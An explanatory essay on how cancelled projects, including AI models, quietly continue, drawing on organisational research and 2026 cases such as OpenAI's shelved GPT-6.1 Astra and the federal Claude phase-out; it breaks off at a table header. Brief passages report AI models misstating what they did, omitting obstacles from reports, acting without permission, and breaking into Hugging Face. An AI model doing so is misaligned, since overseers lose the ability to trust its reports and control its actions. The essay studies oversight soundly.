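# How cancelled AI projects continue through hidden transfers of staff, money and materials, and how leaders can detect and prevent it

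## What it means for a cancelled AI project to continue

Organisations cancel AI projects for many reasons, such as poor performance, a fault found in safety testing, objections from a legislature or a lack of money. Cancelling a project withdraws permission to work on it, but the engineers still have jobs and logins, the suppliers still have contracts, and the trained model is still on a server. Sometimes people use these resources to continue the project under a new name or in another department, while whoever cancelled it believes it has ended.

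There is little public evidence about cancelled AI projects that continued. Most of the well-documented cases concern surveillance programmes, weapons and search engines, and some involve no trained model. They are still useful because staff, budgets, contracts and files move between offices in much the same way whatever the project was building.

### Stop orders and hidden continuation

A stop order is an instruction to end or suspend all or part of a project, given by someone with the authority to do so. Hidden continuation is work that is covered by a stop order but goes on without the knowledge of people entitled to know whether it has stopped.

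The people entitled to know include whoever ordered the project to stop, any board or legislature that oversees it, and anyone to whom the organisation has formally promised a stop, such as a regulator or a treaty partner. A journalist who is merely curious about the project is not entitled to know. Work can count as hidden continuation even if nobody set out to deceive, because the definition does not depend on motive.

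Plenty of legitimate activity can look like hidden continuation. Wind-down is work that the stop order allows for a limited time so that staff can close the project in an orderly way. Salvage is the open and permitted reuse of parts of a cancelled project, such as code or data, for another purpose. In an open revival, someone with the authority to restart the project does so and tells the people who need to know.

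Bootlegging is research that employees pursue without formal approval, whether or not anyone has forbidden it. Organisational researchers use the term creative deviance for cases where an employee continues to pursue an idea after a manager has told them to stop. Hidden continuation is creative deviance that the employee also keeps quiet about.

### What is left when an AI project ends

An AI project consists of staff, data, code, compute and weights. To train a model, engineers write code that runs data through a very large set of adjustable numbers, measures how far the output is from what they wanted, and changes the numbers slightly to reduce the error. The code repeats this many times. The final numbers, called weights, are the trained model, and anyone with a copy can run it or train it further. Engineers also save copies of the numbers during training, which they call checkpoints.

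Compute is the computing power used to train or run a model. Engineers measure it in chip-hours or in total arithmetic operations (FLOP). For example, a thousand chips running for ten days use 240,000 chip-hours. The staff know which experiments failed and why, and often nobody has written that down.

Copying a model's weights leaves the original in place, so an inventory on closing day shows nothing missing. A model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. By contrast, whoever closes a car plant can sell the presses and see that the floor is empty, and moving the presses to another site takes lorries and leaves the old site without them.

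No one can reliably recall a copy either. Sam Altman, chief executive of the AI developer OpenAI, said in 2025 of a model the company planned to offer for public download that "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back" (The Hans India, *Sam Altman Confirms Indefinite Delay of OpenAI's Open-Source Model Over Safety*). A private copy that nobody recorded poses the same problem on a smaller scale. Developers do protect saved copies. OpenAI listed checkpoint encryption and stricter isolation among the steps it took to secure its work on GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of September 2026.

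Resuming a cancelled project is also fairly cheap, because the most expensive part of a large model is usually the original training, which the organisation has already paid for. A handful of people with the weights and a modest number of chips can run the model, adapt it to a new task or train it a little more. They cannot build a new frontier model (one of the most capable of its day), because that still takes more compute than most organisations have.

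### Who does not know, and what has moved

Every case can be classified by two questions, the first of which is who does not know that the work continues. Subordinates may be hiding it from their leaders, or an agency may be hiding it from the legislature that funds it. If the leadership itself is hiding the work from outside authorities, it is a covert project.

Who can check whether a cancelled project has continued, and how, depends on who is being deceived. A director misled by her own team can still open the accounts, read the access logs and interview staff, but a misled regulator gets most of its information from the people concealing the work.

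Outsiders can easily get this wrong. When the US Congress closed the Pentagon office behind Total Information Awareness, a counter-terrorism data-mining programme, some of the projects moved to intelligence agencies. But *Pentagon's terrorism research lives on at other agencies* (Sniffen, 2004) reported that Congress had itself agreed to fund such work in a classified section of the legislation, so the work was hidden from the public but not from Congress as an institution.

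The second question is what has moved: people, money, materials (weights, code, data, equipment) or compute. Each leaves different records. Staff moves appear in reporting lines, and money appears in contracts and cost centres (the headings under which an organisation books a group's salaries and expenses). Copies of files may appear in access logs, and compute may appear in a data centre's usage records.

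A single trace rarely shows whether a cancelled project has continued. When Google shelved Dragonfly, a censored search engine for China, managers told the engineers that other cost centres would fund their next projects, and The Intercept later reported that employees disagreed about whether the work had really ended. Sometimes no staff, money or materials move, and the same people continue the work under a different project title on their timesheets.

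Five invented cases show where the lines fall.

- A bank stops work on a credit-scoring model and gives the team thirty days to archive the code and delete customer records. On day twenty the engineers are still changing code so that the archive will run, which is wind-down. On day forty-five they are still at it, and the director who signed the order thinks they finished a fortnight ago. Now it is hidden continuation, although the work looks just as it did before.
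- An insurer cancels a chatbot that settles claims. With the director's written permission, another team takes the speech-recognition code for the company's phone line. That is salvage. If the team later rebuilds claims settlement on top of it and tells nobody, the permission no longer covers what it is doing.
- An engineer at a carmaker spends Friday afternoons on a parking model that nobody approved and nobody forbade. This is bootlegging with no order to breach. Then her manager finds out and tells her to drop it, and she shifts the work to Sunday evenings. The manager is now the one who does not know, and all that has moved is a few hours of her time.
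- A laboratory's board ends the training of a model. The head of research copies the last checkpoint to another team's storage, where three people go on training it under the label "evaluation baseline". People, weights and compute have moved. No budget line has changed, so an auditor who looks only at the accounts will find nothing.
- A retailer cancels a pricing model and reassigns everyone who worked on it. Nobody remembers the scheduled job that retrains the model every Sunday night on new sales figures, and it runs for five months. This counts too, and nobody lied. A finding of hidden continuation is not yet an accusation.

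### Amazon's recruiting tool

In 2014 Amazon began building software to score job applicants from one to five stars. *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018) relies on five anonymous sources who knew the project. A team in Edinburgh grew to around a dozen people. It built 500 models, each for particular jobs and locations, and trained them to recognise some 50,000 terms from past candidates' résumés.

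Most of those résumés, from a ten-year period, had come from men. The models marked down résumés that included the word "women's", as well as graduates of two all-women's colleges. Amazon edited the programs to treat these terms neutrally, but could not guarantee that the models would not discriminate in other ways. The models also recommended unqualified people, and their results were close to random. Executives lost hope, and Amazon disbanded the team by the start of 2017.

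One of the people told Dastin that Amazon now used a "much-watered down version" of the engine for chores such as removing duplicate candidate profiles. This fits the definition of salvage. It also avoids the fault that ended the project, because finding duplicates doesn't require judging candidates' merit.

Another source said that a new team in Edinburgh was trying automated screening again, this time with a focus on diversity. This is better described as a revival, with the same purpose and the same risk of bias. Dastin does not say whether the new team started from any of the 500 models, or who approved it.

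Nothing in the account suggests that anyone misled the executives who ended the first attempt. The "secret" in the headline refers to the original experiment, which Reuters was the first to report, and the article mentions no public promise by Amazon to stop. The evidence is slight, though, because the claims about the reuse and the new team each come from one unnamed person, and Amazon declined to discuss the technology's problems.

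### GPT-6.1 Astra and its successor

OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra is a harder case, because it is less clear what the company stopped. On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the model, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, explained the decision in a Wall Street Journal interview that also ran in Mint as *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*. The model had regressed in two areas. It was not always honest with users about what it had and had not done, and it pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission, at times turning to outside tools even where that might be unsafe. Jain said in a statement quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* that the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

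All of this concerned the release. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model release over safety concerns*, Jain separated safety inside the company from safety for users, and claimed an "extremely high bar" for shipping to users. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) divides a model's life into research, internal deployment (employees use it for practical work) and external deployment. The September decision blocked external deployment. The November post also includes the phrase "holding back models like GPT‑6.1 Astra when we need more time", which sounds more like a postponement than the headlines did. Further research on the model, or in-house use of it, would not violate any order that OpenAI has announced.

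Cancelling only a model's release can leave considerable risk in place. As Mint noted, many of the publicly known security incidents with OpenAI's agents involved internal models that the company never meant to release.

OpenAI also stopped work in other ways that year. In July its models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI then paused certain frontier training for two weeks and continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls. It held back some larger runs of reinforcement learning (training by reward) for longer, restarted one of them on 28 August, and later published this timeline. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had also deactivated an unnamed, unreleased model that played a key role in the break-in. Nobody runs a deactivated model, but somebody could switch it back on as long as a copy of its weights exists. "OpenAI stopped the model" could therefore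 mean that it stopped training it, running it or selling it. An order that does not specify which is hard to enforce, because it is unclear what would break it.

On 17 November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. Whether it is the cancelled model under another name depends on what makes two models the same project, and there are several possible criteria.

A project's name is a poor guide to whether it continued after being cancelled. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* compares the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol with a GPT-6.1 Sol that was already on sale, so "6.1" was never the name of a single, cancelled model.

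A firmer test would be whether the new model was built from the cancelled model's weights. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) described GPT-6.2 Astra as a new version of Astra that followed a scrapped update, but did not say whether OpenAI had built it from GPT-6.1 Astra. Even knowing this might not settle the question, because developers can pass on a model's abilities without copying its weights by training another model on its outputs, a method called distillation.

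Another question is whether the fault that led to the stop is still there. The thezvi newsletter post *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes the system card, the safety report that OpenAI published with the new models. The new models performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests (tests of whether a model does what people want), but "were more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work". This resembles one of the complaints about GPT-6.1 Astra, the shelved model. But the comparison is with GPT-6 Astra, so it does not show how far OpenAI had fixed the shelved model's faults.

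Judged by purpose, the two probably belong to one project, since both were meant to be the next Astra. None of this suggests that OpenAI hid the work. It announced that it was holding the model back, and a spokesperson said the same day that more models were in development and would be out soon, as Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards* reported. OpenAI then launched the successor publicly.

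The writer of a stop order can settle in advance what counts as continuing the project by adding a successor clause, which extends the order to renamed, transferred or derived versions. What the clause covers should depend on why the project was stopped. If the model's abilities are the danger, the clause has to cover the weights and anything distilled from them. If the objection is to the purpose, as with a censored search engine, the clause has to cover any new project with that purpose, even one that reuses nothing from the original.

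As of early December 2026, there is no publicly proven case of a frontier AI developer secretly continuing work on a model it had cancelled. This is only weak evidence that it has never happened, because such work would be hidden and most of what outsiders know about the fate of shelved models comes from the companies that shelved them.

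## Why people keep working on projects they were told to stop

There is no proven case of this at an AI developer, so an explanation has to come from other workplaces. Researchers have studied engineers, advertising staff, managers and government officials who continued work after someone in authority had decided against it. An engineer may continue out of attachment to an idea, a manager to defend a decision that turned out badly, and an official because they expect the order to be forgotten.

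Most people who are told to stop a project probably do. *Stealing Fire* (Mainemelis, 2010), the article that defined creative deviance, mentions a laboratory experiment by Staw and Boettger in which people tended to follow even obviously flawed orders. The interview study *In direct breach of managerial edicts* lists four responses to an order to stop: an employee can drop the idea and think of others, drop it and propose less in future, leave the company to pursue it elsewhere, or refuse, which is the only response that counts as creative deviance. But a leader who wants the work to end should also consider employees who resign, because they take their knowledge with them.

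### More ideas than money

To explain why some organisations see more defiance than others, Mainemelis borrowed from the sociologist Robert Merton. Merton argued that people break rules when a society teaches them to want something but gives too few of them a permitted way to get it. In a company, people learn to want a successful new idea, and the permitted way to get one is a manager's approval.

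Mainemelis's argument starts with a firm that encourages new ideas by praising inventors in speeches, setting creative targets, and assuring staff that nobody will suffer for a bad suggestion. Staff respond with more proposals. They don't need permission to have an idea, but developing it takes time, materials and equipment, and the firm never has enough for every proposal. Mainemelis calls this shortfall structural strain.

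Suppose a laboratory can support five projects and its staff propose twenty, so managers must turn down fifteen. If a campaign for new ideas then raises the number of proposals to forty, managers must turn down thirty-five, and they will disappoint many people whom the campaign has just encouraged to care about their ideas.

Two practices usually considered good management add to the pressure. One is giving staff autonomy, which gives them easier access to equipment and budgets and makes them more willing to take risks. The other is giving an idea time to develop before judging it. This leads to better judgements, but people grow more attached to an idea the longer they work on it, so a late rejection hurts more.

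The amount of defiance also depends on enforcement. Mainemelis expects less of it where punishment is swift, severe and certain. An organisation that values new ideas above obedience will seldom punish this way, because staff might see it as an attack on inventiveness. It will punish some cases and overlook, forgive or reward others. It will also treat the disobedience and the invention separately, so that it can reprimand someone for breaking an order or honour the same person for persistence, depending on the outcome. Staff learn that defiance is risky but sometimes rewarded. The organisation gets a few extra inventions, and the employee takes the blame if the work fails.

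*Stealing Fire* makes this argument without new data. The five successes it opens with, including Pontiac's Fiero car and the film *The Godfather*, only illustrate the argument. Later researchers have tested the part about strain. *Creativity and the Arts of Disguise* (Mainemelis and Sakellariou, 2022) cites three studies, published between 2015 and 2020, as evidence that high strain pushes work out of approved channels. *Disobeying the Leader*, by Shukla, Bennett and colleagues, notes how little empirical research there is and proposes a further motive, the feeling that an idea is one's own property.

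*In direct breach of managerial edicts* gives some support to the claim about uneven enforcement. The researchers asked staff at a British software company and a British media agency to name their most creative colleagues, then interviewed four managers and the ten people with the most nominations. One product designer had kept working on a forbidden idea at home. Her manager found out when she had almost finished and did not reprimand her, and she was keen to do it again. A developer at the software company finished a product in his spare time after the firm had abandoned it as too complicated. He got an award, even though he described the company as having "zero-tolerance for disobedience".

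Several interviewees also thought that managers used cost as an excuse. All the interviewees said that mid-project changes of manager or reporting line made them more likely to defy orders. One developer said she lost her funding because a new manager wanted nothing to do with his predecessor. She stopped work, but the episode damaged her trust in the creative values the firm advertised. The researchers advise managers to explain in detail why they reject an idea and why they punish some acts of defiance. The advice is sensible, but the study cannot show that it works, because it covered only a few people whom colleagues had identified as unusually creative.

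Mainemelis assumes that when a manager rejects a new idea, nobody can know at the time whether the manager is right. That is reasonable for a commercial product, but it fits some stop orders badly. A legislature may have banned what an AI system does, or testers may have found that a model deceives its users. In those cases the order doesn't rest on a guess about the market, and a brilliant result would not show that it was mistaken. The theory may still explain why staff defy such an order, but it gives managers much less reason to tolerate it.

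### What unapproved work achieves

The best-known figures on hidden research come from *Going Underground* (Criscuolo, Salter and Ter Wal, 2014), a study of a large technology company given the name Neptune. Neptune's scientists and engineers must declare the time they spend on each project, and managers audit the declarations. Unlike Google or 3M, Neptune gives nobody free time for private projects.

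In 2010 the researchers sent an anonymous survey to all 600 senior scientists and engineers on Neptune's technical career track. 408 replied, and 238 of them gave answers complete enough to analyse. The survey asked how far they agreed with statements such as "I am running several pet projects that allow me to learn about new areas". It also asked what share of a typical week they spent on unofficial side projects in 2010 and what share they had spent in 2007. The average answer for 2007 was 14 per cent, or about two-thirds of a working day each week.

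The researchers measured success by the company's own innovation rating. A committee of line managers awards the rating each year for contributions to new products, processes and designs, and it affects pay and promotion. 24 per cent of the sample held the top rating.

People who did more unofficial work were more likely to get a top rating. An increase of one standard deviation in their score on the pet-project questions raised the chance of a top rating by 6 per cent. Spending 23 rather than 14 per cent of the week on unofficial work in 2007 raised the chance of a top rating in 2010 by 17 per cent. Both figures are for a hypothetical employee with an earlier top rating in a fairly successful unit, so they are not averages for the whole workforce.

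The researchers also tested whether success leads to bootlegging because top performers get more leeway. Time spent on unofficial work in 2007 predicted ratings in 2010, but ratings in 2008 and 2009 did not predict unofficial work in 2010. This is some evidence against that explanation, although people were recalling how they had spent their time three years before, and the study had no second company for comparison.

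The benefit depended on the unit. Extra time on unofficial work made no difference to a person's rating in units with poor innovation records or in units where few colleagues did such work. Partway through the period, Neptune brought in stricter selection of early-stage projects, and the average time people reported spending on unofficial work fell. Those who increased theirs anyway were less likely to earn the top rating.

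This study measured unapproved work, and its bootlegging questions did not cover whether a manager had told the respondent to stop. It therefore doesn't show that defiance is beneficial, though people sometimes cite it as evidence of this.

The researchers did hear about defiance in their interviews. A senior engineer and a colleague had taken a product idea to their managers, who told them that customers would hate it. The pair made the product by hand and gave it to people living nearby, but the managers dismissed it again. The pair then showed them that nine of ten testers loved it. The engineer said that getting data "changes the whole power balance". A manager who rejects an idea can expect its supporters to return with evidence, which they can only get by continuing to work on it after the rejection.

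Criscuolo and colleagues advise managers to tolerate some bootlegging. This can be compatible with enforcing a stop order. A director can allow Friday-afternoon experiments and still insist that a particular project is over, as long as staff can tell the two apart.

### How people hide it

Mainemelis and Sakellariou are among the few researchers who have watched people conceal a project while it was going on. They studied a subsidiary of a multinational confectionery company. Headquarters had made a television commercial for a new chocolate bar and expected its subsidiaries to use it with as few changes as possible, but the subsidiary's general manager and marketing director wanted their own campaign. Sakellariou sat in on fourteen of their meetings, and the researchers also interviewed eight people and collected internal emails.

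The managers did not keep the whole campaign secret. They moved it back and forth between approved and unapproved channels. Going unofficial gave them freedom from headquarters, and going official again gave them money and legitimacy. The researchers identified four methods:

- concealing some things while disclosing others
- choosing when to act and when to inform
- exploiting gaps in the hierarchy and in what headquarters knew
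- presenting the results as a success for both sides

The subsidiary's managers were evading company rules. Nobody had formally ordered them to stop, but their methods would work just as well against such an order. Because the managers themselves were evading the rules, headquarters would have learned little by asking them whether the subsidiary was complying.

A cruder method is to show managers a decoy project. Robert Sutton, who studies organisations at Stanford, gave an example in a 2004 talk, *Two Weird Ideas That Work*. After Warner bought the games company Atari in the 1970s, the new managers told the designers to stop making games and write household programs instead. The designers showed their bosses mock-ups of software for storing recipes and balancing a chequebook, and went on making games. Sutton gave no source for the story. If it is accurate, a manager could have exposed the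 hidden work by asking to use the recipe program.

### Managers who defend an earlier decision

Like the engineers, the person who approved a project, argued for its budget and perhaps promised results also has something invested in it. Staw (1976), in *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy*, tested what happens when such a decision goes wrong. In the experiment, 240 business students played an executive dividing research money between two divisions of a company. Half first chose one division to receive $10 million, while the others read that a predecessor had chosen. Staw then told some students that the chosen division had done well and others that it had done badly, and asked everyone to split a further $20 million between the two.

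Students who had made the first choice themselves and seen it fail gave the failing division about $13 million on average. In the other three groups, the favoured division got roughly $8 million to $9 million. Staw's explanation was that people responsible for a failing decision invest more in it because they want to show that they were right all along. Researchers call this escalation of commitment. Staw's 1981 review, *The Escalation of Commitment To a Course of Action*, adds that investing more sometimes does recover a loss, which helps the escalation continue.

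The original result has not held up well in direct repetitions. In the mid-1980s Singer and Singer made 96 people responsible for the failed choice. They reinvested 46 per cent of the money on average, against about 65 per cent in Staw's experiment, so they slightly favoured the other division. FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists two more recent attempts, a failed one by Białek and colleagues (2021) and one with mixed results by Schultze and Schulz-Hardt (2022), which tested whether a change of responsibility reduces escalation. However, *Cleaning Up the Big Muddy* (2012), a meta-analysis by Sleesman and colleagues, pooled a much larger body of work and found that people escalate more when the first decision was their own. The tendency is probably real but weaker and less reliable than the 1976 figures suggest.

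Escalation also differs from disobedience, since Staw's students were allowed to spend the money as they liked. The research does give a reason not to put a project's original sponsor in charge of closing it, because a newcomer has less to defend. But Schultze and Schulz-Hardt's result was mixed, so nobody should rely on a change of manager alone.

Continuing a cancelled project can also be rational. Near the end, most of the money has been spent, and a small further sum may be enough to finish. An AI team whose model has completed its expensive training is in this position, and its members can honestly argue that stopping would waste nearly everything and save very little. They may be right if the project was cancelled over cost. But the argument doesn't justify continuing a project cancelled because it was dangerous, since a nearly finished model is closer to doing harm than one barely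 started.

### Officials who expect to outlast the order

Government officials have often been in their jobs longer than the person giving them orders, and expect to remain when that person has gone. Morton Halperin, who worked in the Pentagon and on the National Security Council staff in the 1960s, wrote in *Bureaucratic Politics and Foreign Policy* (1974) that officials may fail to carry out a president's decision because they do not know what the president wants, are unable to do it, or disagree with it. Career officials tend to believe that what is good for their own organisation is good for the country, so an order that cuts back its work looks to them like a mistake.

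Few officials openly refuse an order to stop. They can delay until the president's attention moves elsewhere, or fail to pass the order on to the people who must carry it out. They can do only what the wording requires. They can also keep materials back, as CIA staff did with shellfish toxin after President Nixon ordered such stocks destroyed. Most of this looks like ordinary slowness to an outsider, and it is hard to discipline anyone for it.

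People can also be wrongly accused of resisting an order. For years, the American Jupiter missiles in Turkey were often cited as an example of resistance. In *Essence of Decision* (1971), the political scientist Graham Allison recounted that President Kennedy had ordered their removal well before the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, and was angry to find them still in place. The historian Barton Bernstein later checked the documents and found that the memorandum of August 1962 had asked what action could be taken to get the missiles out, which is a request for options. Kennedy may well have thought he had ordered the removal, but the officials had no written order to remove any missiles.

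Government agencies close quite often, contrary to the related claim that they hardly ever do. That claim goes back to Herbert Kaufman's *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976), which found that 148 of the 175 organisations inside the US executive branch in 1923 still existed in 1973, a survival rate of 85 per cent. Comparing two dates misses any agency founded after the first and abolished before the second. David Lewis's *The Politics of Agency Termination* (2002) corrected for that by following agencies from their creation, and found that 62 per cent of those set up after 1946 had since ended.

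Kaufman also observed that when an organisation did disappear, its activities usually passed to some other unit. Total Information Awareness projects, for example, moved to intelligence agencies after Congress closed the office running them. The number of closed offices, which both Kaufman and Lewis counted, is therefore a poor measure of how much work stopped.

### What happens after a leader finds out

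In *Leaders' responses to creative deviance*, Lin, Mainemelis and Kark (2016) distinguished five ways leaders respond when they discover defiance: forgiving, rewarding, punishing, ignoring and manipulating, which means turning the episode to the leader's own advantage. They studied 226 pairs of leaders and employees at two advertising firms in China, and compared each leader's response with the employee's later behaviour.

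Of the five responses, forgiving and punishing affected whether employees defied orders again, while rewarding, punishing and manipulating affected how creative their later work was. Only punishing affected both, so a leader who punishes an employee can expect to change their creativity as well as their obedience. According to Mainemelis and Sakellariou's summary, defiance lowered employees' creative performance when their leader was manipulative.

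Rewarding is missing from the first list, which is perhaps surprising. The study did not find that rewarding people for defying their leaders led them to do it again. However, it followed only the people who had defied their leaders, not the colleagues who watched. Those colleagues matter a great deal in Mainemelis's theory, because they form their expectations from how the organisation has treated other people. An award to one rule-breaker may therefore lead many others to expect similar treatment.

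The setting also limits how widely this lesson applies. At an advertising firm, a forbidden idea will probably waste only some time, so a leader can wait to see whether it turns out well. When testers consider a model unsafe, the order to stop is meant to prevent work from continuing until the result is known. It is sensible to respond promptly when someone breaks such an order, however good the work was. Mainemelis expects this kind of response to deter disobedience, but the same theory suggests that staff may also propose fewer ideas. A leader can limit that effect by issuing few such orders and explaining why they differ from an ordinary rejection.

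### House, Gold and the people nobody remembers

The most popular story about defiance is about Chuck House, an engineer at Hewlett-Packard who was working on a large electronic display in the late 1960s. According to Mainemelis, he disobeyed an order to stop after a market study came out badly, and later disobeyed the same order from David Packard, the company's co-founder. In Sutton's version, House said he was going on holiday, drove around the country and came back with orders worth a couple of million dollars. The display succeeded, and the company later gave House an award.

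The citation that Mainemelis reproduces, headed "Medal of Defiance", praises House for defying market surveys that had put worldwide demand at no more than 50 displays. By the time of the citation, Hewlett-Packard had shipped 17,769. The citation omits that House had also defied his managers. This fits Mainemelis's account of how disobedience is separated from invention, because the company could celebrate House without telling other engineers to ignore Packard. Sutton, quoting from memory, worded the award differently, as being for "extraordinary contempt and defiance beyond the normal call of engineering", which makes the insubordination the whole joke. Whichever wording is right, engineers at the company would have known the story.

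People can defy authority for the sake of others. Shukla and Kark (2020), in *Now You Do It, Now You Don't*, give the example of Brigadier General Daniel Gold. In 2005 Gold pressed on with Iron Dome, a system for shooting down rockets, although many in the Israeli defence establishment thought the idea crazy. He said he wanted to save lives. The State Comptroller, Israel's public auditor, criticised him for proceeding without full authorisation. Gold later received the Israel Defense Prize, in 2012, and Iron Dome protected Israeli towns in 2012 and 2014.

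On that account, Gold worked without some of the approvals he needed, which is closer to bootlegging than to disobeying an order to stop. People cite Gold and House together as proof that good engineers should ignore bad orders, but House's case supports this better because he was told to stop and his product then succeeded in the market.

But both men are famous because they succeeded. An engineer who defies an order and produces nothing has good reason to keep quiet, and so does the manager who failed to notice. Suppose a hundred people at various companies carry on with forbidden projects and five succeed. The company histories will record only those five. Criscuolo and colleagues similarly criticize earlier research for looking only at bootleg projects, which gave a biased picture.

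Even Mainemelis, who is sympathetic to defiance, expects it to lead to a useful product less often than approved work does. Managers are more likely to reject risky ideas in the first place, and people who work in secret have less money and get less advice. When a forbidden project does succeed, he expects the result to be more radical. One example is the scientist at the Japanese firm Nichia who developed bright LED lighting. He ignored his boss's written orders for months and caused several explosions in his laboratory, but his work helped to start a multibillion-dollar industry.

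## Writing a stop order that can be followed and checked

People can follow a stop order only if it makes clear what to stop and by when. An auditor needs the same information to judge whether they have stopped. Two American orders from 2026 are useful examples because reporters followed one for seven months and the company behind the other published its own account as it went along.

In February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude, a family of AI models made by Anthropic. The order is an imperfect guide to closing a research project, because it dealt with the use of a finished model and left Anthropic free to develop new ones. But the officials who drafted it still had to decide what to cover, how long agencies would have to comply and who would be exempt.

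### The order to stop using Claude

Anthropic had refused to let the military use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons, while the Defense Department wanted to use it for every lawful purpose. *Trump orders U.S. government to stop using Anthropic* (Ma, 2026) reported that on 27 February Trump published a post directing every federal agency to "IMMEDIATELY CEASE all use of Anthropic's technology". The post also allowed a six-month phase-out for "Agencies like the Department of War", the administration's name for the Defense Department. Trump did not list the other agencies that qualified, so a civilian official could not be sure whether their agency had to stop immediately or had six months.

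The United States and Israel attacked Iran the next day. *Trump's strike on Iran and the new breed of AI wars* (Angelo, 2026) cited a Wall Street Journal report that the military had used Claude in the attack despite the president's order. But the Pentagon was one day into its six-month wind-down, so this use was permitted. The wind-down was loose because staff could keep using Claude for anything, including new operations, and not only for the work of replacing it.

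A memo of 6 March from Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, set more detailed rules. According to CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*, commanders had 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. Only Davies could grant exemptions, and she would consider them only for mission-critical work with no viable alternative. Applicants also had to submit a plan for limiting the risk. A Reuters report in Newsmax (2026) adds that contracting officers had 30 days to notify contractors, who then had to certify full compliance by the 180-day deadline. Commanders were to begin with the most critical systems, such as those for nuclear weapons and missile defence.

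Two weeks later, a Reuters article carried by Air Force Times (2026) reported that some people were delaying the replacement. A Pentagon technologist said that some staff were "slow-rolling" it because they were still using Claude to build automated workflows. The chief information officer of one federal agency planned to go slowly, betting on a settlement before the deadline. Other staff complied because, as one official put it, "no one wants to end their career over this". The head of one contractor said certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months, at least twice as long as the whole phase-out.

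All of this delay also counted as permitted wind-down, because the deadline was still months away. As reported, the memo did not forbid staff to build new things with Claude before the final date, and it set no earlier milestones, so an office could do nothing for five months and still comply.

The hardest episode to classify came in April. Axios' *Scoop* reported that the National Security Agency (NSA), an electronic intelligence agency within the Defense Department, was using Mythos Preview, then Anthropic's most powerful model. One source said its use was spreading in the department. The 180 days had not run out, but an agency winding down its use of a supplier does not normally take up the supplier's newest product. An exemption from Davies would explain it, but Axios mentions none and the Pentagon declined to comment, so outsiders cannot confirm one. The NSA's use of Anthropic's models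 lasted into the summer. In June, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that some of the agency had only just lost access to another Mythos model.

Meanwhile, a California court suspended the president's directive and one of two supply-chain-risk designations in March, and ruled for Anthropic again in August. MeriTalk reported that an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation on 25 September, which let the Pentagon continue to exclude Claude. The March suspension affects how to judge civilian agencies' purchases. FedScoop's *Anthropic faces different government responses as Pentagon battle continues* cites procurement records showing that the Federal Communications Commission ordered Claude in May and July. Those orders would have breached the directive's instruction to "immediately cease" if it had still been in force.

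### A deadline that moved

Whether anyone used Claude after the deadline depends on which deadline applied. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's original six months ended on 27 August, and the 180 days in the March memo ended on 2 September. But Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026) reported that Davies signed a second, almost identical memo on 2 April, which again allowed 180 days "from the date of this memorandum". That moved the deadline to 29 September. The Air Force Research Laboratory told its contractors to finish by 1 September, to leave time for paperwork.

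On 10 September Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, said the move off Anthropic was about 90 per cent complete. He was referring to classified systems and expected to finish by the end of the month, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). The remaining 10 per cent was late by the dates publicly known in March, but the April memo still permitted it as wind-down.

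On Monday 5 October the Pentagon told the BBC that it "has ceased the use of Anthropic products". The BBC's report, republished by MyJoyOnline as *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, also quoted people familiar with the matter who said that the department had been using Claude "as recently as last week", including in operations against Iran. The deadline was Tuesday of that week, 29 September. Use on the Monday or Tuesday was part of the wind-down, but use from Wednesday onwards would have broken the order unless Davies had exempted it. This is the only episode that may have broken the order, and the public evidence cannot settle whether it did, because the sources did not say which day Claude was used.

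The accounts also disagree about Maven, a data platform that the contractor Palantir runs for the Pentagon. Michael said in September that all the Maven work had moved off Claude months earlier. The BBC's sources described Claude as embedded in Maven and widely used there during the dispute. Both could be true if the late use was outside Maven, but nobody has published a list of systems with the date each one switched.

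None of this proves hidden continuation. Michael openly gave reporters a figure for the unfinished work, and nothing in the reports shows that staff misled Davies or Hegseth about what they were still using.

Contractors had a different problem, because each office that passed the order down wrote its own version. The Air Force issued its implementing order on 21 May, 49 days after the April memo, although the text fills less than a page. The research laboratory's notice to industry is dated 9 July, 98 days into the 180, though some of its contractors had heard earlier. The law firm Mayer Brown's *DoW’s Anthropic Ban Goes Live* (2026) describes certification forms with different scopes, deadlines and wording, sometimes from two offices of the same agency. One form was so badly drafted that a contractor could arguably tick either box. Large contractors then wrote their own forms for suppliers,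 so a small firm might receive several incompatible forms in a week.

Such a completed form is weak evidence that anyone has stopped. If two firms tick the same box but understand it differently, an auditor cannot combine their answers. Many firms also did not know the true answer, because software companies build on one another's products and a buyer may not realise that an application relies on Claude.

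### OpenAI's partial pause

OpenAI's summer pause began as an emergency measure after its models broke into Hugging Face in July. The company stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever a run could execute code or use tools with access to the internet. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, says staff soon restored a limited way of running code and then reviewed workloads one by one. Some resumed under the new controls, and others needed changes first.

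OpenAI imposed a further restriction on 7 August, the day after it concluded that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, an unreleased model. Under its safety rules, a model is critical if it can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company would pause all internal activities involving Astra "that do not yet meet" a new set of security controls.

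OpenAI's three posts from August and September, together with what the company told Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, give this picture:

| Activity | What happened to it |
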